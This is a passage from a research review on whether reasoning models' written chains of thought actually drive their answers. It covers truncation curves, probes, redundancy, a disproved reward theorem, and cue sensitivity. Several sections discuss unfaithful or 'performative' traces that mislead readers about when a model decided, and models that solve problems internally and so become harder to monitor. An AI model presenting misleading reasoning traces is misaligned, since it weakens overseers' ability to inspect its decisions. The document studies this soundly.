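Counting changes in the answer shows when it last changed, but not whether the model reached it gradually. Scalena and colleagues studied this in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME), GPQA Diamond and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. One sentence, the commitment boundary, usually accounted for most of the rise in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the jump at that sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

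In Gemma 4, the boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, so the model wrote more than three quarters of its reasoning after its answer had arrived. In gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43–68%, which leaves between a third and a little over half. In every trace Scalena and colleagues evaluated, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels after the boundary. They conclude that the model's family matters more than task difficulty, whereas *Reasoning Theater* found that difficulty matters.

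The researchers do not claim that the reasoning before the boundary is for show. Many traces from gpt-oss-20b passed through one or more confident wrong answers first, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.69. On MATH-500, traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The wrong guesses largely recurred when the researchers sampled several traces for the same problem. In a typical pair of traces, 71% of the distinct guesses appeared in both. The model seems to be working through a problem's plausible answers, so the claim that reasoning is explanation applies only to what comes after the boundary.

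The reasoning after the boundary often reads like doubt. Sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" are about as common there as before it. A reader who took these words at face value would think the answer was still unsettled, although the forced answer had stopped changing.

To test whether the later text influences the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME. They raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5 each, then forced a new answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

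The gap is large, but the model saw different amounts of text in the two conditions. When the researchers damaged the reasoning before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model saw only the damaged part. When they damaged the reasoning after the boundary, they kept the whole trace, so the model still had the undamaged reasoning that first produced the answer. That undamaged reasoning must account for part of the gap.

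Results from Zhai and colleagues suggest how much this could matter. They gave a judge model pieces from different positions in correct traces on MATH-500. From the last 5% of a trace by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the judge reached the correct answer every time. The end of a trace usually repeats the result, so an undamaged ending might well have made up for a damaged beginning. Scalena and colleagues did not report a balanced test, which would alter the early numbers and leave the ending in place.

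Their figures also count against the strongest version of the claim about influence. With half the late numbers altered, the model changed its answer in 28% of runs, even though it still had the complete text up to the boundary, which on its own had always produced the original answer. The late text could therefore override the early text. The model may simply have copied an altered result from the end of the trace, but even then it was taking its answer from the written text. If an internal state had fixed the answer regardless of the later reasoning, the answer should not have changed.

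The choice of traces also affects the results. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. Including them would move the average settling point earlier, so the selection understates their case that answers settle early. But it favours their case that answers settle suddenly, because every trace they kept must contain a rise in confidence of at least 0.5.

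Scalena and colleagues describe the answering cue as a mild intervention that pushes the model to answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. They also warn against treating the text after the boundary as useless, since it could help the model estimate its confidence or prepare it for later questions.

### How little of the trace is enough

Zhai and colleagues claim the most redundancy. They took 60 problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic questions, and 150 from MATH-500, and sampled three traces per problem from each of four reasoning models. They counted a step as redundant if it came after the first correct forced answer. The table gives the average percentage of redundant steps, first when the models answered from their own traces and then when GPT-4o-mini answered from those traces as an outside judge. The last column covers only the hardest of MATH-500's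 five difficulty levels.

| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, outside judge | Hardest MATH-500 level, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 | 84.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 | 82.6 |

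When the models answered from their own traces, redundancy ran from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the typical trace needed only its first step. Studies using related methods also find a lot of surplus text. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, found that 52–88% of tokens were written after the answer was recoverable. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which covers six models, reports substantial overthinking, but the amount varied considerably from one sampled trace to another. Zhai and colleagues saw less variation. Across repeated traces of the same problem, the standard deviation of redundancy averaged 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

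The outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowers every figure to between 31% and 60%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is real and not just the result of a model reading its own style of reasoning generously. The judge does rule out the explanation that only the original model can use a partial trace. However, GPT-4o-mini can also do mathematics, and it may not be able to set that ability aside even though the researchers told it to rely only on the reasoning provided. They did not test what it would answer with no reasoning.

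In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 141 steps to count the ways to seat people in a circle when certain people may not sit together. The first step set up a calculation by inclusion–exclusion, a standard counting method that adds and subtracts overlapping cases, and this was enough for the judge to give the right answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore count the other 140 steps, or 99% of the trace, as redundant. But the first step only set up the calculation, and the judge evidently carried it out itself as it answered. The example shows that the first step was enough for a capable solver, but not that DeepSeek-R1 had settled on an answer by then.

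Another example supports their reading better. A problem about the domain of log x² requires only noticing that x cannot be 0, which DeepSeek-R1 stated in its first step. It then spent 85 more steps deriving the same conclusion in other ways and considering whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. At the other extreme, in a 45-step trace that converted a number to another base, the judge could not recover the answer until the last step.

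Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from the middle of traces while keeping the rest. Across the four models, only 205 of 11,549 deletions (less than 2%) changed a correct answer. This shows that few steps are essential on their own, but they may still matter together. For example, if a model states an intermediate result three times, deleting any one statement does no harm, but deleting all three might.

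The redundancy figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. The main results give 69.0%, but the researchers obtained about 76% each time when they varied the minimum length of a step to check that the results did not depend on how they divided traces into steps. They describe the 76% as matching their reported value.

### The argument from rewards

Zhai and colleagues also explain why models would write so much unnecessary text. They present a theorem that, under a reward for correct final answers that ignores length, the best strategy has an infinite expected reasoning time. If the theorem were right, the reward itself would produce long tails of unnecessary text, regardless of the model, the training data or the learning algorithm.

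The theorem treats a problem as a task that needs K successful moves, where K is at least 1. At each step the model chooses one of three actions. It can try to advance, which succeeds with probability p (between 0 and 1) independently of earlier attempts. It can idle, which covers checking and rephrasing and never makes progress. Or it can stop and answer. If n is the number of successes when the model stops and T is the number of steps taken, training maximises

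J = P(n ≥ K) − λ · E[T]

where E[T] is the expected number of steps and λ is the cost of each one. A reward that ignores length has λ = 0, which leaves only the probability of success. The theorem states that no strategy with a finite E[T] is then optimal.

The proof starts from any strategy with a finite E[T] and improves it. Whenever the original strategy would stop with fewer than K successes, the improved one keeps trying to advance until it has K. Every attempt has the same chance of succeeding, so it gets there eventually with probability 1. The original strategy is supposed to do worse because it makes some finite number of attempts, M, and according to the proof, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, which is greater than zero. The original strategy would therefore sometimes fail and could not be optimal.

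The theorem as stated is false. The model can try to advance until it has had K successes, then stop. This strategy always succeeds, so no strategy can beat it, and it takes K/p steps on average. For example, if the problem needs three successes and half of all attempts succeed, the model stops after six steps on average. The improved strategy in the proof is also a counterexample, because it always succeeds and adds at most K/p steps on average to a strategy whose expected length was already finite.

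The error is in the formula (1 − p)^M, which holds only if the number of attempts does not depend on their outcomes. For example, if K = 1, p = 1/2 and the model stops at its first success, then a run that stopped after four attempts must have succeeded on the fourth. The probability that all four failed is 0, but the formula gives 1/16.

We can repair the theorem by assuming that the model never gets feedback on which attempts succeeded. It must then decide when to stop without any signal that it has done enough. In the example with K = 1 and p = 1/2, the probability of failure is 1/2 after one attempt, 1/4 after two and about 1/1,000 after ten, but it never reaches zero. Because another attempt always improves the model's chances, stopping later is always better, and the only optimal strategy is never to answer, which suggests that the assumption is too strong.

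The repaired theorem also supports a different conclusion from the one Zhai and colleagues draw. It makes long reasoning optimal because each further attempt makes a correct answer more likely. With a limit on the number of steps, which every real model has, the best strategy would be to use every step to try to advance and never idle. The theorem therefore describes a model whose later reasoning is useful, although Zhai and colleagues set out to explain later reasoning that isn't.

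If the model can see its progress, it earns 1 whether it stops as soon as it has K successes or idles for another thousand steps first. A reward that ignores length therefore permits padding without favouring it. This is enough to explain why training might leave a habit of padding in place, but something else must determine whether the habit appears. Real models probably fall between the two cases, with some idea of whether they have solved the problem but no certainty. For them, going on after the answer has settled can be a sensible check.

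Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to distilled models, arguing that a student inherits its teacher's strategy. Even if the theorem held for the teacher, it would not follow that it holds for the student, because the student learns only from traces that finished.

Some of the growth in response length during training that people had taken for deeper reasoning may have come from the training formula. DeepSeek-R1 learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. A long wrong response therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages longer wrong responses. When the researchers removed the division, wrong responses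 no longer grew steadily longer during training.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with the same reward, changing only the algorithm. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under a related algorithm, GSPO. The reward in both runs included a small penalty for responses close to the maximum length. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, responses grew longer under GSPO too. The theorem concerns the best possible strategy, not the path that training takes, so these results do not contradict it directly. They do contradict the claim that it explains trained models regardless of the algorithm or data.

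Other theories predict a finite reasoning length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning settles on a best length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that training consistently favours shorter correct responses, and observes that responses lengthen on problems the model cannot solve.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing whether rewarding correct answers without regard to length pushes models towards endless reasoning. They gave two distilled R1 models more reinforcement learning on eight mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for failing to put an answer in the required box. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model's responses became 54% shorter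 and the larger model's 40% shorter. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm, which in the form they used favours shorter responses when rewards are positive and longer ones when they are negative. In a separate run on four problems that the smaller model never solved, its responses grew longer during training.

Average accuracy rose slightly in both models, but only because of a large gain on science and engineering questions. On the three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. The experiment undermines the argument from rewards but supports the observation that the argument was meant to explain. These models could produce about half as much text with only a small loss of accuracy in mathematics, so much of the original text contributed little to the answer. However, the retrained models may have learned to reason more directly, rather than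 reaching the same answers at the same points and stopping sooner.

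## The case that the curve measures how hard the question is for the model

A model that can answer a question without reasoning will usually give the same answer wherever a researcher cuts its trace. A flat curve may therefore show only that the model could answer at once, and a late-rising curve may show only that it had to reason first. If so, models use reasoning on the questions that require it, and the amount of text after the settling point depends largely on which questions the researcher asks.

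### Correcting for favourite letters

This explanation dates from 2024, when Bentham and colleagues repeated the 2023 comparison of model sizes, which had covered only one series of models. They tested three openly available families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 and the related, larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and a version of Pythia tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion). They kept the same eight tasks and measure of unfaithfulness, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

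In Llama 2, agreement rose with model size. In Pythia, it followed the V shape of the original results, falling until models reached 1 billion parameters and then rising. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own.

The left arm of the V was odd because the smallest Pythia models could not yet do the tasks. Their answers matched so often because they tended to pick particular letters. The correct option in the TruthfulQA questions was always (A), so a model that always picked (A) would look accurate on them.

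To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffling the options in between. They divided the original measure by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter both times. This lowered the weak models' scores and flattened the V. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation (R²) in the corrected scores, but only 2.5% in the uncorrected ones.

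Bentham and colleagues doubted that a measure that tracks accuracy so closely could reveal much about faithfulness. If it did measure faithfulness, a capable model would be misdescribing its reasoning on nearly every task it does well. They suggested that a capable model may instead hold in its parameters the information that a trace would spell out, and can use it without writing it down.

However, the division itself produces part of the correlation. Consider four invented models that answer questions with four options.

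| Invented model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks (A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always picks the correct option | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Always picks the same wrong option, whatever its letter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The corrected score is high for any model that chooses by the content of the options, because a shuffle leaves the option it prefers under the same letter only a quarter of the time. The last model scores 4 even though it never answers correctly. Real models that choose by content tend to be accurate, so the corrected score would rise with accuracy even if the models all used their traces in the same way.

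The objection holds even without the correlation, because high accuracy alone can force answers to agree, as on ARC Easy in 2023. One of Bentham and colleagues' results fits it less well. If difficulty determines when models stop relying on their traces, they should stop at a smaller size on easier problems. But on addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 depended on its trace more than the other two sizes did, with both two-digit and three-digit numbers. With only three sizes to compare, though, the experiment could easily have missed a shift.

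More recently, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared such measures with human judgement, using a benchmark of traces that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. It scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, so chance is 0.5. Knowing only whether the final answer was wrong gave 0.696, which equalled or beat every specialised measure. Only a language model prompted to judge the traces did better, at 0.782.

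Of the traces that people marked unfaithful, 69% ended in wrong answers, whereas the 2023 measure of unfaithfulness is highest on tasks that models get right. The first comparison is between single traces and the second is between whole tasks and models, but people who read the traces and researchers who count unchanged answers still seem to be finding different things. The specialised measures did somewhat better than chance among correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, but none did detectably better than chance among wrong answers.

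### Questions on which the answer never moves

Averages over whole models can't show whether the questions with unchanging answers are the easy ones. In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked this by making open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B answer before the trace began and again after each sentence. Several models gave the same answer throughout on nearly half of the MMLU questions. In the one Llama 2 model whose results were broken down by subject, unchanging answers were less common in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

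When the answer never changed, it was also more likely to be correct, generally by over 20 percentage points. The questions where reasoning changed the answer were harder to begin with, so the lower accuracy on them doesn't show that reasoning was harmful. When reasoning changed an answer, it more often replaced a wrong one with a right one than the reverse. Wang and colleagues concluded that models settle their answers to simple questions before reasoning, and that reasoning improves accuracy on the others.

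They used the model's own accuracy to identify easy questions, which makes the argument somewhat circular. A model that knows an answer will be both accurate and steady, so the two will rise together whatever role the trace plays. A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model would be better evidence.

Wang and colleagues also found reasoning errors in about 20% of traces that ended in a correct answer. The difficulty explanation predicts some of these cases, because a model that could have answered without the trace can still answer correctly when the trace contains a mistake. But in the examples they examined, the model's confidence fell noticeably at the wrong steps, so the text was affecting the model even where it did not change the answer.

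### An easy benchmark and a hard one

*Reasoning Theater* has the most detailed evidence on question difficulty in large reasoning models. Researchers at Harvard and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The easier questions, which mostly require recall, came from a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones came from GPQA Diamond. All the questions have four options.

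At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They forced an answer from the model and recorded the probability of each option. They trained a probe on the model's activations. They also gave the question and the partial trace to another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to identify the answer the trace had reached or indicate that the trace had not reached one.

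A simple probe that used the activations for one token at a time predicted R1's final answer on MMLU only 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The researchers succeeded with an attention probe, which learns which tokens matter and combines the activations from all of them. The best one was right 88% of the time, averaged over every position in the trace. They trained it on MMLU, and it worked on GPQA Diamond without retraining.

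On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the outside reader caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To measure the gap, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, computed the curve's slope in each twentieth of the trace, and averaged the difference between slopes. Suppose the forced answers rise steadily from 85% to 100% accuracy over the trace while the outside reader goes from 35% to 100%. With the length of the trace set to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, and the gap is 0.50.

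The table gives the measured gaps, along with the results of stopping each trace once the probe was confident enough and taking the probe's answer.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between forced answer and reader | Tokens saved by stopping early (%) | Accuracy (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4 | 100.8 |
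| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1 | 98.2 |

R1's forced-answer gap is 0.505 on MMLU but only 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, its forced answers started ahead of the outside reader's and barely improved, while on GPQA Diamond the two moved together. Because the model and its training are the same on both benchmarks, a general habit of deciding first and justifying afterwards doesn't easily explain the difference. It seems more likely that R1 reasons when it doesn't yet know the answer.

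The contrast is much weaker in gpt-oss-120b, whose gaps on GPQA Diamond are still more than half as large as on MMLU. Difficulty is therefore not the only influence, which agrees with Scalena and colleagues' finding that the model's family mattered more. The measure can also miss a lag between the text and the model. If the forced answers stayed 30 points ahead of the outside reader throughout, the slopes would be equal and the gap would be zero. The reader could also decline to answer, while the model had to pick an option, so a trace that leaned towards (B) without settling on it might count for the forced answer and against the reader.

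The early-stopping results make the division between easy and hard questions less sharp than the gaps suggest, because the hard questions also came with a good deal of spare text. On GPQA Diamond, R1 could drop a third of its text without losing accuracy. With a lower confidence threshold of 80%, it could drop half and keep 97% of its accuracy. On MMLU, stopping early lowered accuracy by 3% in R1 and 5% in gpt-oss-120b, relative to the full traces. Some of that loss may come from errors by the probe, and some from cutting off reasoning that would have corrected a mistake.

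### Smaller models

If difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, a weaker model should need more of its trace on the same questions. *Reasoning Theater* tested this by running distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. The test excluded GPQA Diamond because it was so hard for the small models that their answers clustered on a few options.

In the full R1, the probe could decode the final answer early in the reasoning trace. In the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, its accuracy stayed level for much of the trace and rose late. In the smallest model, it began near chance and rose steeply in the second half. The researchers suggest that larger models store more of the answers in their parameters. Bentham and colleagues proposed a similar explanation two years earlier.

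The overall pattern supports the difficulty explanation, but the full R1 differs from the distilled models in training as well as size. Among the distilled models, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters made little difference.

Forced answers and probes also diverged in the distilled models, where the probe became more accurate as the trace went on while the accuracy of forced answers stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that the forced-answering prompt puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A truncation curve from one of these models could therefore stay low even after the activations contain the answer, making the question look harder for the model than it is.

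### What backtracking tracks

If a model writes apparent changes of mind even when it already has its answer, those changes are performative. The researchers had Gemini label every step in which R1 appeared to backtrack, reconsider or suddenly realise something. They then picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

The confident traces had 2.0 such steps per hundred, and the others had 4.5. Backtracking in the strict sense was rare in both, at 0.1 and 0.3 per hundred. The researchers conclude that these steps reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The rates support the weaker claim that the steps are about twice as common in uncertain traces. They still appear in traces where the model's internal confidence never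 fell below 90%, and there the wording can't reflect doubt about the final answer, at least as the probe measures it.

It was also unclear whether backtracking happens close to shifts in the probe. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to backtrack within ten steps of a shift as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the backtracking tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed considerably with the window length and threshold used. Backtracking thus gives some indication of whether a model is uncertain about a question, but not of when its answer changes.

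Two of R1's traces show how much the cases can differ. In the first, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the second, the question was what a line of Python 3 would print. R1 first leaned towards B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 noted that the question specified Python 3 and switched to C, and the probe switched at about the same time.

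In the second example, the probe was about as confident in B partway through the trace as it had been in the history answer, but a later step of reasoning still overturned that answer. High confidence partway through a trace is therefore not enough to show precommitment. The question also comes from MMLU, the supposedly easy benchmark, so a question's difficulty for the model matters more than which benchmark it belongs to.

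### Why the easy traces still count as performative

R1 knows the answers to many recall questions, so its forced answers to them are right from the start, and nothing about that is suspicious. The researchers go beyond this difficulty explanation and call the traces on easy questions performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer in which it is already confident.

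The charge of performance depends on the reader's failure to find the answer in the text, which a truncation curve doesn't measure. If R1 had begun the history question by writing that the answer was B and that it would now check the other options, the forced answers would have been just as accurate and the truncation curve just as flat. But the outside reader would have known the answer too, and the gap would have disappeared.

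The researchers' summary of *Reasoning Theater* adds that the term does not imply deception. The paper borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant, clear and no more long-winded than necessary. A reward for correct answers encourages truthfulness and relevance but does little for clarity or brevity. The summary also acknowledges that it may be sensible for a model rewarded only for accuracy to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

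The two positions therefore agree about the curve but differ about the reasoning trace. On the difficulty view, the trace on an easy question is merely unnecessary. The researchers hold that it also misleads anyone who reads it to find out when the model reached its answer or how sure it was.

They also go beyond the claim that the model *could* have answered early. The probe reads activations from the original trace, where nobody has asked for an answer, so it is better evidence than a forced answer that the information was already there. But no single token reliably held the answer, so the probe had to combine information from many tokens, and the model may not have combined it at that point. Even if it had, the Python example shows that the answer could still change.

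### When reasoning can't help

Questions that aren't easy can also produce flat curves. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast world events. The model received each question with related news articles and gave a short written answer and a probability. The researchers compared its normal answers with those it gave when they left the thinking block empty.

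The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different source. The questions had no list of options, so chance agreement should be low. The model's stated confidence also hardly depended on reasoning. On the test questions, its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

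Agreement of 67% may be close to the most one could expect. When an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family reasoned through the same question repeatedly, only 66% of its answers matched the most common one, even at the lowest sampling temperature, where outputs vary least. The share fell to 30% at higher temperatures. If the larger model varies about as much, an immediate answer predicts its usual conclusion about as well as another full round of reasoning would.

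Sarfati and colleagues take the results as evidence that the answer is mostly set before the reasoning begins. On about two thirds of questions, reasoning made the model more confident in its leading candidate. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

These questions were hard for the 8-billion-parameter model, which answered about 37% of them correctly. It scored between 86% and 94% when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and between 26% and 33% when they did not. When the larger model's immediate answer was wrong, the correct answer was usually not among its candidates. More reasoning is unlikely to supply a fact that is in neither the articles nor the model's memory.

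The curve depends on how much reasoning adds to what the model can do without it. Reasoning adds little when the model already knows the answer and also when it has no way to find it, so very hard questions can give flat curves, as easy ones do. This would account for Datta and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, where the answer often stayed the same throughout and was almost always wrong. Steep, late-rising curves should come from questions in between, such as a calculation that is too long for the model to do internally but manageable when written out.

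The corrected version is harder to distinguish from precommitment. A forecaster that keeps a wrong answer because it has no better candidate will look just like one that keeps it because nothing in the reasoning could change the answer. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add the missing fact to the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Harder problems without written work

In the past year, models have become able to solve much longer problems internally. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, includes pre-release tests of how difficult a mathematics problem new models could solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while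 the limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are for people, so they provide the outside measure of difficulty that Wang and colleagues lacked.

OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a written trace when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately before any further training. Some architectural changes also help.

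Both findings bear on the leftmost point of the truncation curve, where the model has to answer with no trace. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark would take a student 5 minutes and half would take 20. Two models solve all of them when allowed to reason. Without reasoning, one can solve problems that would take the student up to 6 minutes, and the other can solve those that would take up to 40. The first model's curve starts at about 50% and rises to 100%, while the second's is flat at 100%. A researcher who saw only the curves might conclude that the second model was deciding its answers before reasoning, although the models differ only in how hard a problem each can solve without reasoning.

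Better prediction of text is enough to raise this ability, so curves can become flatter from one generation of models to the next without any change in how the models learn to use their traces. *Reasoning Theater* found its contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond in R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and a newer model may answer many of the harder questions immediately. A low starting point on a fixed set of questions could therefore disappear within a year. To keep testing whether models use their reasoning, researchers will have to replace the questions as models improve and check each time that the model cannot already answer them without a trace.

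## The case that a forced answer is not the model's settled answer

Both of these explanations assume that the model has already reached the forced answer by that point or could reach it at once. Mo and colleagues object that the cue itself may have produced the answer. In their example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B works on a competition problem whose answer is 46. They forced an answer every 64 tokens, and the model gave 37 at ten cuts in a row. A program that ended the reasoning after three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37, but the model answered 46 when it finished its trace.

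Ten matching answers would be strong evidence if they came from ten separate attempts. In self-consistency, a common technique, the model solves a problem several times and takes the most common answer, so correct attempts can outvote a mistaken one. Ten cuts in a single trace share most of their text, so whatever produced 37 at the first cut is still there at the tenth. Mo and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement shows only that an answer persists under one cue, not that the reasoning has finished.

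### How often early agreement is wrong

They ran the same model three times on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. In each trace they looked for the first run of three successive forced answers that matched and contained no hedging word such as "wait" or "but". They found one in 1,477 of the 1,500 traces. The answer at that point was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the full traces. Matching answers are either both right or both wrong, so the first agreed answer must have differed from the model's final answer in at least 40% of traces.

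The researchers added a second model, Qwen3-8B, and two sets of competition problems, and dropped the condition about hedging words. Half of the first agreements now came within the first tenth of the trace. In those cases, the agreed answer was correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished its reasoning. In the few traces that first reached agreement around the middle, the agreed answer was correct 77% of the time.

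Mo and colleagues say that agreement among forced answers tracks correctness once a trace is complete. That holds for the 186 traces in which every forced answer was the same, 97.8% of which were correct. But the 1,205 traces in which the last five forced answers matched were correct 90.4% of the time, no better than the average for all traces.

Some early answers are clearly not conclusions. One problem asked for the cosine of an angle. The model answered 0 at the first 27 cuts, which covered nearly half the trace, then mostly gave option letters, although the question had no options. It settled on the correct answer, −24/25, only for the last seven of 57 cuts. Another problem asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The forced answer was "D" for more than two thirds of the trace, although this question had no options either, and the correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut.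 The model seems to have been completing the cue in a familiar format while it was still calculating.

Two annotators labelled all 134 cases from an exploratory run in which the forced answers had agreed on something wrong. In 57% of them, the model had not converged on any answer, and the forced answer was an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess. Another 19% were format errors like the "D". The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 25%. The researchers acknowledge that the run's short agreement window makes unfinished answers more likely to be included. The labels also depend on people judging when a model has settled, and they could miss this if, as the early-settling view holds, a model can settle before its writing shows it.

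These results are strong evidence against treating a run of identical forced answers as a decision. They are weaker evidence against published settling points, because researchers locate those by comparing forced answers with the final answer. In the cosine trace, the 27 zeros count as disagreement with the final answer, and the settling point comes when −24/25 appears for good. A placeholder can make a truncation curve flat only if it happens to match the final answer, which is unlikely with open answers and more likely with four options. Placeholders are a bigger problem for the low part of a curve, where low agreement may mean that the cue came too soon, not that the model was leaning towards another answer. Some of the answer changes that Datta and colleagues counted may likewise be changes from one placeholder to another.

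### The same cut with two different cues

If a forced answer is one the model has already settled on, the wording of the cue should make little difference. Mo and colleagues tested this at 46,360 positions in 652 finished traces. At each position they tried two cues on the same text, their own, which asks for an answer in a box, and one from CertaIndex, a published method for stopping reasoning early. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

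The two cues differed in overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so neither was simply worse. A firm but mistaken belief doesn't explain the early disagreement either, because both cues should then have produced the same wrong answer.

However, the two cues produced the same answer 46% of the time even in the first tenth of the trace. The problems have open answers, so two arbitrary guesses would rarely match, although both cues might sometimes produce the same placeholder, such as 0. A model may also lean towards an answer without being settled on it, and give that answer under one cue but not the other. Many early forced answers are therefore fragile, but some probably reflect what the model has worked out. The cues still produced different answers 16% of the time late in the trace, when the model has often written its answer down, so some of the disagreement at every stage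 may come from the cues themselves.

Mo and colleagues suggest counting an early answer only when two differently worded cues produce it. They have not tested this, but adding the check to a truncation curve would take little compute.

### The search for a safe stopping rule

An obvious remedy is to require more matching answers before trusting the answer. The table shows what happened in 3,420 traces when the researchers forced an answer every 128 tokens and stopped after a given number of identical answers. The savings account for the tokens spent forcing answers.

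| Matching answers required | Traces stopped | Stopped at an answer other than the final one (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,167 | 60.3 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 3,037 | 33.7 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 2,888 | 20.5 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 2,577 | 13.7 | 43.6 |
| 12 | 2,045 | 10.6 | 32.0 |
| 24 | 887 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 611 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Requiring more agreement helps at first, but the share of premature stops levels off at about 7%, by which point the rule saves little. The row for 12 matching answers contains the 216 premature stops mentioned earlier, which prevented 155 corrections and preserved only 16 correct answers. Mo and colleagues point out that some imbalance is inevitable because about 93% of the traces end correctly, so stopping early can lose many more correct answers than it can preserve. Still, the 155 lost corrections show that the reasoning after a stable forced answer can change the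 outcome.

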